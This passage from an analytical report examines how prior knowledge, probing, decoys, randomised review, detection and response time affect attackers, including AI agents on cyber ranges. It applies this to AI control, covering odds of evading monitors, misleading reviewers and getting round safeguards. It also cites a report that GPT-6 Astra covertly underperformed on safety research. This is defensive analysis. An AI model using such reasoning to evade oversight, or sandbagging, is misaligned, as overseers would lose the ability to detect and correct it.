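| A fixed chance of success for each action | Nothing about the other actions | Up to 1,000 machines |
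| Probabilities over possible set-ups | Which set-ups to rule out, and so the odds of other actions | 7 machines, or about 100 after splitting up the problem |

The limit of seven machines comes from the number of possible states. Even in the simplest tests by Sarraute and colleagues, each machine had three possible states, so every extra machine tripled the total. Eight machines produced more than 6,500 states, and the program ran out of memory just reading the problem. More memory would help only a little, because each added machine would still triple the number of states.

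To get around this, Sarraute and colleagues split the network into parts and used the full model only for attacks on single machines. They could then plan for about 100 machines and 100 attacks in under 37 seconds. On networks small enough to solve both ways, the split plans scored 1.96% lower than the full model's plans on average and 14.1% lower at worst. Those networks had at most six machines, and the average loss grew with network size, so the small average is weak evidence about a network of 100.

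The plans also differed from those of a full-knowledge planner. Core Security's tool scanned everything before it planned, while the new planner scanned only when the result could change its next move. In one example from Sarraute and colleagues, the planner has four possible attacks. It makes one quick check relevant to the two most promising, then tries the better one without first identifying the machine's operating system. It already rates one system as likely, and confirming this would take more time than it saves.

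Sarraute and colleagues left it to future work to test whether such plans perform better. Several years later, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) still called it uncertain whether the approach outperformed planning on an attack graph. The approach's clear advantage was that it did not require knowledge of every machine's settings.

The planner still needed to know the network's layout, the firewall rules and the full list of attacks, and it needed a sensible starting belief. For that belief, Sarraute and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge at the last security test and estimated how often people had updated their programs since. Planning took longest when the last test was neither recent nor very old. Little has changed soon after a test, and long after it most programs have probably reached their latest version, so an attacker with very old information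 may be less uncertain than one with fairly old information. Hoffmann wrote in 2015 that the question of where attackers in general should get their starting belief was "still wide open".

Real intruders can't always list the possible results of an action in advance. Miller, Alford and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organization, call this unbounded uncertainty in *Automated Adversary Emulation*. When an attacker checks whether a machine has a certain flaw, the answer is yes or no, and a plan can cover both. But an attacker who gains access to a machine that holds other people's login details may find accounts they had never heard of, and no plan can include a branch for each of them. Miller and colleagues concluded that an attacker has to plan a little, act, look at the result and plan again.

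Language models work this way almost by default. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) explains how hacking agents sample the target, describe it in ordinary text, and consult that description before each step. When a failed attempt locks an account or crashes a server, part of the description becomes false. An older planner needs explicit instructions to discard that part, but a language model can often identify the outdated part without them. This approach lacks the guarantees of a formal model, but it removes the need to list every possible state, which had limited older planners to a handful of machines.

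### How probing can replace knowledge

A small calculation shows how much prior knowledge helps an attacker. Suppose ten routes to a goal look alike from outside, but only one is open. An informed attacker takes the open route at once. An uninformed attacker tries the routes in random order, and guards have a 20% chance of catching each wrong try.

The open route is equally likely to come at any position in the uninformed attacker's order. If it comes first, there are no wrong tries to survive. If it comes third, there are two, and the chance of surviving both is 0.8² = 0.64. Averaging over all ten positions gives the chance of reaching the goal unseen:

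(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹) ÷ 10 = (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ÷ (10 × 0.2) ≈ 0.45

Knowing the route in advance therefore raises the attacker's chance from 45% to 100%. The size of this advantage depends almost entirely on the guards.

| Chance that guards catch each wrong try | Uninformed attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

If the guards never catch a wrong try, both attackers always succeed, and the uninformed one needs only four or five extra tries on average. Probing without being caught can therefore replace prior knowledge. With a hundred routes and the same guards, the uninformed attacker's chance of success falls to 5%, but without guards that attacker still gets in and only needs more time.

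Partial knowledge also helps. An attacker who can rule out five of the ten routes beforehand has a 67% chance of success against the original guards. A published policy could help an AI that much even if it left out the details.

Probing only works if the attacker can tell when an attempt has failed. This is easy with a computer login, which either works or returns an error within seconds. A person who tries to mislead a safety inspector may not find out for months whether the inspector believed them. The example also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't close off a route that would have worked.

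On Zero Energy, the agents could run the experiments that Zorz described with little risk, because no security team was there to investigate a clumsy one and remove the agent. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record is strong evidence that it can learn what it doesn't know by probing under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about a setting in which one bad guess could end the attempt.

The models started with some relevant knowledge. The network ran on widely used products, and a model can learn a great deal about those from manuals and research papers in its training data. Of the five parts, the agents lacked the layout and the weaknesses but had a good general grasp of the rules and of what their actions would do. An AI facing one laboratory's internal procedures would have less prior knowledge to use.

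An attacker can also make up for missing knowledge by repeating a cheap attack. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that on several challenges, models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, at around $2 a run. If the runs are independent, five of them at the lower rate have an 83% chance of at least one success, for about $10. Irregular judged that so few repeats were unlikely to set off an alarm, and counted such challenges as solved. That is reasonable for a website that receives thousands of visits a day, but it would not be for a control where someone reviews every failed attempt.

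### Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

The cleanest way to measure the value of information to an attacker is to vary how much of it the same attacker gets. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested GPT-4, the strongest model in their study, on 15 publicly known software flaws. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws when given their published descriptions, but only 7% (one of the 15) without them. Even without the descriptions, it identified the right flaw a third of the time, but it could rarely exploit it.

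For a while, people cited that drop as evidence that AI could follow instructions for an attack but not find one. The drop is now mainly of historical interest, although later tests with better models showed a similar gap.

BountyBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, tests agents on 40 flaws in real software for which companies had paid rewards. In one task the agent has to find a flaw without being told what to look for, and in another it receives details of the flaw and has to exploit it. In the original tests, the best agent at finding flaws succeeded 12.5% of the time, while a different agent did best at exploiting them, with a success rate of 67.5%.

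CyberGym, by Wang and colleagues (2025), tests agents on 1,507 past software flaws and gives them one of four levels of information. At the lowest level, the agent gets only the faulty program's code. The second adds a written description of the flaw, the third adds a record of the crash it causes, and the highest adds the repair that programmers later made. An agent running on GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of tasks at the lowest level and 17.1% at the highest.

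Scores have risen a lot since then. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 83% on CyberGym. However, CyberGym's headline scores come from the level that gives the agent a description of the flaw, so they don't show whether strong models have closed the gap between informed and uninformed attackers.

Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra on real products are better evidence on that point, because the model was given a goal but no suggested route. Across all difficulty levels, it solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks differ from those in the 2024 experiment, so the 38% can't be compared directly with the earlier 7%. But the results do show that the best models no longer fail at nearly every task when the description is missing.

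Extra information probably still helps. In its web tests, Irregular found that agents performed worse when given a broad scope. This fits the ten-route example, since pointing an attacker at the right area removes wrong routes.

Developers have started to treat the ability to work without information as a danger sign in itself. OpenAI's *path to astra* sets out the conditions for the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. A model can qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

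### Decoys and false information

Defenders can also give the attacker false information by using decoys, which are fake machines, accounts or weaknesses that exist only to waste an intruder's time or reveal their presence. In the ten-route example, adding ten fake routes lowers the uninformed attacker's chance of getting in from 45% to 25%, but the attacker still always gets in if nobody catches wrong tries.

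Polad, Puzis and Shapira tested the idea in *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019), using a model of 80 machines from a real organization's network. They placed fake weaknesses at random on some of the machines. Their simulated attacker knew the network's layout and saw a list of weaknesses on every machine, but could not tell that one was fake until an attempt to exploit it failed. It then crossed that weakness off and planned again. The researchers compared the results with those from the same network without fakes.

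| Machines with fake weaknesses | Cost of the attack | Planning time | Plans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.46 times | 2.5 times | 2.2 |
| 30% | 1.53 times | 3 times | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 4.7 times | 3 |

The first few decoys produced most of the benefit. With decoys on half the machines, well over a hundred in all, the attacker ran into only two on average before finding a genuine route. Careful placement works better. On networks of up to 20 machines, the researchers used a search program to place the decoys, and the attacker fell for every one.

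The number of plans is a more trustworthy guide to the disruption than the cost column. Polad and colleagues took the cost of each step from a standard score for how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness. Higher scores mean easier weaknesses, so their measure assigns higher costs to easier steps.

The simulated attacker also keeps everything it has gained and tries again until it reaches the goal, so the experiment could only measure delay. Decoys can stop an attack only if someone is watching them. If a defender had a 20% chance of noticing each attempt on a decoy, two attempts would give a 36% chance of noticing the intruder.

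The Tularosa study tested whether decoys stop working once human attackers know about them. More than 130 professional security testers attacked a practice network. Some testers faced decoys and others did not, and within each of these groups the researchers told only some that there might be deception, which made four groups in all.

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter et al., 2021) analysed the results and found that, compared with testers who had neither decoys nor a warning, those who had both showed the largest change in behaviour. Telling attackers about the decoys did not make the decoys useless. One plausible reason is that the testers knew some machines were fake but not which ones, so they had to doubt the real ones as well. An AI might react differently from people, since it does not get tired or discouraged, but it would still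 have to work out which machines were real.

### Defences that survive disclosure

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a good military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to security in general, and modern cryptography is its best-known success.

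The principle gives a test for any safeguard, which is to assume the attacker has read the whole design and ask what would still stop them. A safe with a good lock passes because a burglar with the blueprints still lacks the combination, but a key hidden under a flowerpot fails because the burglar would know where to look. A control on an AI system also fails the test if it depends on the AI never having read about it, and its designers should expect it to fail in practice at some point.

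Secrecy still has some value. In the ten-route example, hiding which route was open cut the attacker's chance by more than half when the guards caught one wrong try in five. But it made no difference when they caught none, so a defender who relies on secrecy also has to make probing risky. Kerckhoffs's other reason for distrusting secrecy was that many people have to know how a system works, any of them may talk, and replacing a whole system is much harder than replacing a key.

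### Randomised patrols

Most physical safeguards have no key. For example, an attacker who knows the guards' timetable can pick an unguarded gate. Defenders can counter this by choosing which gates to guard at random and as late as possible.

Suppose a site has ten gates and enough guards for four. If the same four gates are guarded every day, an attacker who knows which ones can walk through any of the other six without risk. If the site instead draws four gates at random each morning, an attacker who knows the whole policy, but not that day's draw, still has a 40% chance of meeting a guard at whichever gate they choose. Probing doesn't help much either, because each day's draw is independent of the last.

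The defender's best odds can be uneven when some targets are worth more than others. Suppose there are two gates and one guard, and an attacker who gets through unseen gains 3 at the first gate and 1 at the second. If the guard is always at the first gate, the attacker can always gain 1 at the second. If the guard is at the first gate with probability *p*, the attacker can expect 3 × (1 − *p*) there and 1 × *p* at the second. The defender does best by making these equal, at *p* = 0.75, which limits the attacker's expected gain to 0.75 at either gate. Splitting the guard's time evenly would let the attacker expect 1.5 at the first gate.

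Game theorists call this a Stackelberg security game. The defender commits to a policy, and the attacker studies it before choosing a move. They deliberately assume a well-informed attacker, which applies Kerckhoffs's principle to guards.

Los Angeles International Airport began using the method in 2007. Researchers at the University of Southern California developed a program called ARMOR, which chose when and where police would set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals the dog teams would patrol. It gave more weight to more valuable targets and produced a fresh random schedule each time. A computer is useful here because people who try to be random slip into habits that a patient observer can learn. The airport's use of ARMOR shows that a large organization can run its security this way, but attacks on airports are too rare to tell how many the schedule prevented.

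Hoffmann mentioned these games in his survey but doubted that a single network intrusion was naturally a game, since the contest is basically over once the defender notices the intruder. His doubt concerns the moves and countermoves after an attack has begun, so it does not affect a random draw made beforehand. A company could use such a draw for an AI system as easily as an airport can for its roads. If human reviewers check a random 40% of an AI agent's actions, even an agent that has read the entire policy may not know whether a reviewer will check its next one. This only works if the agent cannot see the draw before it acts, just as random guard assignments only work if an attacker cannot see which gates are unguarded and use one of them without risk.

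## Check whether anyone was watching and able to respond

On most cyber ranges, an agent faces no consequences for clumsy actions. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, The Last Ones had no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Zero Energy had stronger protections, but Zorz noted that it too had no team to respond to an intrusion.

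### The chance of finishing unnoticed

If defenders notice each step of a 32-step attack independently with probability *d*, they miss all 32 steps with probability (1 − *d*)³².

| Chance of noticing each step | First 16 steps go unnoticed | All 32 steps go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% | 44% | 19% |
| 10% | 19% | 3% |

If defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each step of a 32-step attack, they will notice about four attacks in five. If noticing an attack always ended it, a model that finished 60% of its attempts on an undefended range would finish about 12% against these defenders. Retries give defenders more chances to notice the attack. Even if each action has only a 1% chance of being noticed, an attack that needs three actions per step has a 38% chance of going unnoticed.

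*A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), from the American research organization CNA, reached a similar conclusion using a statistical model of intruders and defenders, which CNA checked against real data. In the model, an intrusion succeeded only if the intruder was several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender was at detecting intruders. Since many real intrusions succeed, this also suggests that many defenders detect very little.

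The 32-step calculation is easy to misuse because real steps are not equally visible. Reading a file may look like ordinary work, while creating a new administrator account may raise an alert at once. Suppose defenders cannot see 30 of the steps and have a 50% chance of noticing each of the other two. Applying the formula to the average, about 3% per step, gives the attacker a 36% chance of going unnoticed, but the true chance is 25%. If the attacker can replace those two steps with ones that defenders each have a 1% chance of noticing, the chance of going unnoticed rises to 98%.

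Detection can also change which attack path is best. In the example network, the route through the laptop had the highest chance of success, at 0.189, and the route that used the direct link to the database had the lowest, at 0.10. If the move from the file server to the administrator's machine goes unnoticed 40% of the time, use of the direct link goes unnoticed 95% of the time, and every other step always goes unnoticed, the chance of succeeding undetected is 0.076 for the laptop route and 0.095 for the direct route. An intruder trying to avoid detection would then choose the direct route.

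Security engineers run the same kind of search on buildings. *Evaluating the Physical Protection System Design* (2007), a course text from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a typical facility as having hundreds of paths to a target, each of which an intruder can take by force, deceit or stealth. A capable planner would compare these paths well only if it knew which steps were likely to be detected, and an outside attacker seldom knows that.

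The calculation also assumes that defenders have a separate chance to notice each of the 32 steps, but a single fault can make them miss every step. If defenders notice 10% of steps, an attack has a 3% chance of going unnoticed. If half of all companies have set up their monitoring wrongly and notice nothing, the average chance across all companies rises to 52%.

Finally, someone has to take the alarm seriously. Sandia (2005) counts an intruder as detected only if the sensor works, the signal reaches the alarm station and the guards assess it. In July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters got through three fences fitted with sensors and into the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee. Guards there routinely ignored the perimeter alarms, according to FFT's *The Impact of Unreliable Security Systems on Emergency Response Times* (2025). FFT sells security systems and has an interest in blaming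 unreliable ones, but ignoring alarms does make detection much less likely. If software flags 10% of steps and staff investigate one alert in ten, the real detection rate is 1%, and the attacker's chance of going unnoticed rises from 3% to 72%.

### Time left after the alarm

An alarm at step 32 is of little use. People who protect buildings have long had a method for judging whether an alarm comes early enough. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption at Sandia. The method estimates the chance that guards will reach an intruder before the intruder finishes, and it is simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator.

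For a single sensor, this is the product of three chances. As *EASI Model*, a textbook appendix, sets out, an alarm requires both detection and communication to the guards, who must then have enough time left to respond:

P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(guards arrive in time, given an alarm)

When a path has several sensors, the analyst looks for the critical detection point, which is the last sensor that still leaves the guards enough time to respond. The analyst counts only detection at or before that point.

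The US military design standard *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006) gives example times for a break-in that total 8 minutes 39 seconds. The table uses the midpoint of each range and includes a minute for crossing the open ground. It assumes that a barrier's sensor triggers as the intruder gets through and that the motion sensor triggers as they enter the room.

| Stage | Time taken | Sensor | Time left when it triggers |
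|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 9 sec | Fence sensor | 8 min 30 sec |
| Cross open ground | 1 min | None | – |
| Break through the outer door | 1 min 30 sec | Door sensor | 6 min |
| Break through the inner door | 3 min | Door sensor | 3 min |
| Work inside the room | 3 min | Motion sensor | 3 min |

Now suppose, using invented figures, that the fence sensor works 50% of the time, the outer door's 80%, and the other two 90% each, and that every alarm reaches the guards. If the guards need five minutes, the outer door is the critical detection point, and the two 90% sensors trigger too late to help. An intruder has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance of getting past both the fence and outer door sensors undetected, so the guards interrupt 90% of break-ins.

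| Time the guards need | Critical detection point | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min | Motion sensor | 99.9% |
| 5 min | Outer door | 90% |
| 7 min | Fence | 50% |
| 9 min | None | 0% |

A barrier's value is therefore the delay it adds after detection. For the guards who need seven minutes, an inner door that takes two minutes longer to break leaves eight minutes after the outer door's alarm. This moves the critical detection point to the outer door and raises the chance of interruption from 50% to 90%. A fence that takes two minutes longer to climb would not raise that chance, because its sensor still triggers with 8 minutes 30 seconds left. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook, counts delay from the first detection and advises that the total should equal the guards' response time.

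If no guards are coming, no one will interrupt the intruder, however many doors there are. The doors then protect the room only if the intruder cannot get through them or gives up.

The same race takes place on a network, only faster. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) works an example in which harm occurs at a rate α of 0.02 per second and detection at a rate γ of 0.10 per second, so harm takes 50 seconds on average and detection takes 10. If stopping the attack takes a further *m* seconds, the chance of preventing harm is:

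γ ÷ (α + γ) × e^(−α*m*)

Defenders prevent harm 83% of the time when they respond instantly, but only 46% of the time when they respond after a 30-second delay. With that delay, even perfect, immediate detection would raise the rate only to 55%. A company in this position would gain more from responding faster than from buying better sensors.

An attacker can also compensate for noise by being quick. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every run on the undefended Zero Energy network, but even a slow security team could have revealed a difference between them. Suppose a team took ten hours, on average, to notice an intruder, and its rate of detection was constant. *Defense in Depth* (2019) recommends assuming a constant rate when there is no reason to think an attacker becomes easier or harder to spot over time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would have had a 59% chance of finishing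 unnoticed, and a run of its median length would have had a 21% chance. For a run of GPT-6 Astra's median length, 42.6 hours, the chance would have been about 1%.

For an AI system, the equivalent of guard response time is how long someone takes to read an alert and act on it. If a company reviews its AI agent's payments once a day and the bank sends them immediately, the review cannot stop a bad one. A fixed 24-hour hold on every payment is a static safeguard that would stop nothing by itself, but it would give the reviewer time to cancel a bad payment.

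### Experiments with live defenders

Sperisen and colleagues wanted defenders in tests partly because some hacking challenges have become too easy to distinguish one strong model from another. In 2026, an AI agent solved each challenge in a set in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, though most human participants had failed those challenges in 2025, even with help from chatbots. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may be helping defenders too, which an attack-only test cannot measure. They also warn that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

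The most detailed experiment of this kind, reported in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., April 2026), ran an AI attacker against the same networks with and without AI defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every comparison. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own machines.

On an open-source range, the attacker had an hour to capture markers hidden on the machines. The researchers tried a defender on one machine, a separate defender on every machine, and one central defender with full control of the network.

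| Defence | Markers captured, 6-machine network | Markers captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One machine defended | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| Every machine defended | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central defender | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding one machine achieved little because the attacker used another with the same weakness. A central defender was completely effective on both networks, and on the larger one it cost as little as $1.31.

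The zeros are weaker evidence for active response than they seem. On the larger network, the defenders blocked incoming connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. The experiment scored only what the attacker captured, but a real company would have a serious problem if its customers and staff could not reach its servers. The defenders also did much of this blocking before the attacker had made any progress, which is closer to installing static safeguards quickly than to noticing an attack and stopping it.

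The researchers then used two networks from a commercial provider, both more realistic than the earlier ones. Here the defender had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and complete documentation, while the attacker had to discover the layout.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 11 of 13 machines lost in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 lost in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 lost in 4 h 45 min |
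| Military exercise | 16 machines lost in about 48 h | None lost in 6 h 53 min | None lost in 4 h 39 min |

On the company network, Opus 4.6 took about two hours to detect the attacker and never contained it. It had changed the important passwords but left the monitoring system poorly protected, and the attacker found a new password in that system's records. The defence still tripled the time the attack took. The smaller model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes but left the main weaknesses open and later locked itself out of its own machine. Detecting the attacker earlier did not change the number of machines lost.

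The military exercise contains the clearest case of active response. The defender, Opus 4.6, detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later, and the attacker spent the next six hours failing to get back in. When alias2-mini was the defender, it watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack, but strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, already in place from the start, still kept the attacker out.

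The comparison with the undefended military network is weaker than it looks in the table. The attacker needed several sessions to take all 16 machines, and captured only three in the first session, which lasted just over four hours. Both defended runs were far shorter than 48 hours, although the researchers stopped them because the attacker was no longer making progress.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarize their results as a fall in attacker success to between 0% and 55%. That range leaves out the single-machine defences, which let the attacker capture 60% to 70% of the markers, and the smaller model's failure on the company network. The experiment shows that a defender can make a large difference or possibly none, depending on how good it is, much as Sperisen and colleagues warned.

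The attacker, Opus 4.6, was also unusually easy to detect. The researchers had told it to be stealthy, but it still made thousands of noisy login attempts, and they acknowledge that this probably exaggerates how well defenders would do. Other models are also stronger attackers. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 22 for Claude Mythos Preview, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved a much harder range. Nobody knows whether the same defenders would have contained those models.

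Responders can also become targets. During development, attackers that were blocked went after the defender's machine and the systems running the range. In one run, the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, because both agents shared a computer. The researchers then gave the agents separate machines.

Later evidence from 2026 is thin. In August, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reported that a leading AI model could carry out every stage of an attack on a real network without help. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* described the network as defended and said Claude Mythos was the only model to reach the end of the attack. Booz Allen used security logs and intrusion sensors to score the models. Sensors used only for scoring do not respond to an attack, so the result shows a weakness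 in defended networks only if someone was acting on the alerts. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber security services.

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy still had no responders. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) write that not knowing how AI agents perform against responsive countermeasures is a critical gap. Their own agents often failed for ordinary reasons, such as badly formed commands and mishandled passwords. So an agent's failure on a defended range is only evidence that the defenders stopped it if the same agent succeeds without them.

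### Two readings of an undefended result

Published solve rates overstate how often attacks would succeed against a system with working active response. They include attacks that a security team would have interrupted, and agents get credit for noisy experiments that might have ended the attempt. In July 2026, for example, human reviewers stopped an AI agent, which could not have happened on a range that nobody was watching. The right discount is uncertain, because the reduction in the 32-step calculation runs from modest to almost total, depending on a detection rate that few organizations have measured.

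A test without defenders is realistic for a safeguard that has to work alone. If a company runs an AI agent overnight with a fixed list of forbidden websites and nobody reads the logs until morning, the agent can fail and try again as freely as the models on Zero Energy. A model whose weights anyone can download is in a similar position. Its developer may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but cannot see or stop a stranger trying a thousand ways around the refusals on a private computer.

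Many controls fall between these cases, and a company can't tell which case is closer to its own just from having a monitor. It can find out by triggering an alert without warning its staff and timing how long they take to stop the agent. If the agent could do the damage in less time, the undefended solve rate is the better guide.

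## Compare the network with the physical and social world

A computer network suits an automated attacker in five ways. The set of possible actions is nearly fixed, the same action tends to have the same effect, feedback is quick and clear, failed attempts do little to set the attacker back, and the attacker can check whether it has reached its goal. An AI trying to get around a laboratory's procedures or a bank's approvals may also have to move objects or deal with people, tasks in which it has fewer of these advantages.

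| Feature | Network | Physical action | Dealing with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed action set | Nearly | Only with a ready-made controller | No |
| Effects that repeat | Usually | For rigid objects more than soft ones | Seldom |
| Fast, clear feedback | Usually | Often fast, sometimes unclear | Often slow and ambiguous |
| Cheap retries | Yes, if nobody is watching | Mainly in simulation | Only with a new person each time |
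| Goal that can be checked | Usually | Usually | For a decision, but not for an attitude |

### Actions and their effects

The agents on Zero Energy built some of their own tools, so nobody had listed all their actions in advance. But everything they did reached the other machines as messages, which software handles by fixed rules, most of them documented in manuals. The set of possible actions was therefore close enough to fixed for a planner to work out what it might try.

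Physical movement has no such list. To put a plate in a dishwasher, a robot has to choose where to grip it, how hard to hold it and at what angle to lower it, and each of these can vary continuously. Engineers can simplify this with a controller, software trained beforehand to turn a simple command such as "walk forward" into joint movements. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller. An AI's physical abilities therefore depend partly on what people have already built for its robot.

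Dealing with people is even more open-ended. A caller who wants a receptionist to admit a visitor can say anything, and the receptionist may ask a question the caller did not foresee, such as which manager ordered the work. Language models produce sentences easily, but it is hard to predict which sentence will work.

Effects are easier to predict when they repeat. A program that receives the same input in the same state normally gives the same output. Rigid objects are nearly as regular, and a bead on an abacus slides the same way every time. Cloth is much less regular. A T-shirt dropped twice from the same height lands in two different heaps, so a grip that worked on the first may miss on the second. People also vary, and they remember what happened before. A receptionist has reason to be suspicious when a second caller tells her the same story.

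Poor predictions limit how far ahead it is worth planning. If the prediction for each step is right with probability *r*, independently of the others, a plan of *n* steps goes as expected with probability *rⁿ*.

| Chance that each prediction is right | Longest plan with at least an even chance of going as expected |
|---|---|
| 99% | 68 steps |
| 95% | 13 steps |
| 90% | 6 steps |
| 70% | 1 step |

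If a planner gets each step right 99% of the time, it could plan the whole 32-step attack on The Last Ones in advance and the plan would probably work, but at 90% even a plan for eight steps would be more likely to fail than succeed. A planner can get around this limit by acting, looking at the result and planning again, as Miller and colleagues recommended for networks. This works only if the result arrives in time and the planner can continue after a mistake.

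### Feedback, retries and goals

A robot with a camera can see that it has dropped a box as quickly as an intruder learns that a password is wrong, but some physical results take longer. Builders commonly test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it, for example. People's responses can be both slow and ambiguous. A reviewer who replies "I'll look into it" may be satisfied or may be about to call security. An attacker who gets a result every ten seconds can learn from 8,640 attempts a day, while one who waits a week for each result can learn from 52 a year.

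A tester on a cyber range can reset the machines and try again with little effort, but retries on physical equipment take time and sometimes break things. The robotics company XDOF tests language models on real two-armed robots. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that XDOF's six workstations can run 480 trials a day, or 80 each. To run more, XDOF would have to buy more robots, whereas an attacker practising on simulated machines can rent more computers within minutes.

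Repeated attempts to mislead a person also get harder, because each failure makes the person more suspicious. Suppose a first attempt to mislead a reviewer has a 30% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, ten would give a 97% chance of at least one success. If each failure instead halved the next attempt's chance of success, ten attempts would give a 49% chance, and a thousand would give almost the same chance.

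An attacker can avoid this by approaching a new person each time, as fraudsters do when they send one message to thousands of strangers. A control that depends on one reviewer who remembers past requests is therefore much harder to defeat by asking repeatedly than one that any of a thousand people can waive.

The last feature, a goal that can be checked, is the most widely shared. The models on Zero Energy could confirm when they had recovered the password. Physical goals are often just as easy to check, such as getting a box onto a shelf. Some social goals are too, such as getting a payment approved, but an AI trying to win an inspector's lasting trust could never confirm that it had succeeded. Many safety controls end in a recorded decision, so an attacker could usually tell whether it had got past one, even if it could not tell whether anyone had become suspicious.

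Many routes around a real control would mix these settings. Suppose a route has four steps on computers, each with a 98% chance of success, and one step that requires persuading a person, with a 30% chance. The route succeeds about 28% of the time, and making the computer steps perfect would only raise that to 30%. Results from cyber ranges are therefore of little use for estimating the chance of success on a route like this, unless the attacker can find another route that does not involve the person.

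### One model in four settings

A model's performance can vary widely between settings. GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved every Zero Energy run, has also controlled robots, judged research proposals and attempted office work.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had ten scored episodes per task, each with a different room and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded most often, in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2.

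*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge research, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The model picks the better proposal in each pair, and its score is how often it agrees with experienced researchers. The best model in the original test, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, while the estimate for human researchers was 77%. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 and reported the result in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*.

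In the fourth setting, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

| Setting | GPT-6.2 Astra's result | What counted as success | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs | Recovering one password in scrambled form | GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
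| Simulated humanoid | 61 of 100 episodes | Completing the task in a new room | Claude Fable 5.2: 43 |
| Safety proposals | Below 50% of 92 pairs | Agreeing with researchers | Researchers: about 77% |
| Office work | Below the standard | Work good enough for an employee | Five other models: also below |

The scores of 100, 61 and under 50 aren't on one scale of ability, because a model that does nothing scores zero on Zero Energy and the robot tasks, while one that guesses on the research proposals scores about 50%. Fable 5's 60% is therefore a little over a third of the way from guessing to the researchers' level. With only 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model judges proposals worse than chance.

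The amount of work also differed. The models on Zero Energy could experiment and correct their mistakes for hours, while judging two proposals meant giving a single answer with nothing to experiment on. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

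The tests also weren't matched for difficulty. Most adults can load a dishwasher, but very few could break into Zero Energy. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's scores, 100% on the network and 61% with the robot, therefore greatly understates how much better it does on the network when measured against people.

However, the robot faced more varied problems, because every scored episode had a new scene, while every Zero Energy run took place on the same network.

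A low score may also reflect a model performing below its ability. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that the previous model in the family underperformed on safety research without disclosing it. Nobody has shown that this affected GPT-6.2 Astra's judgements of safety proposals, but it is another reason not to treat that score as a measure of ability alone.

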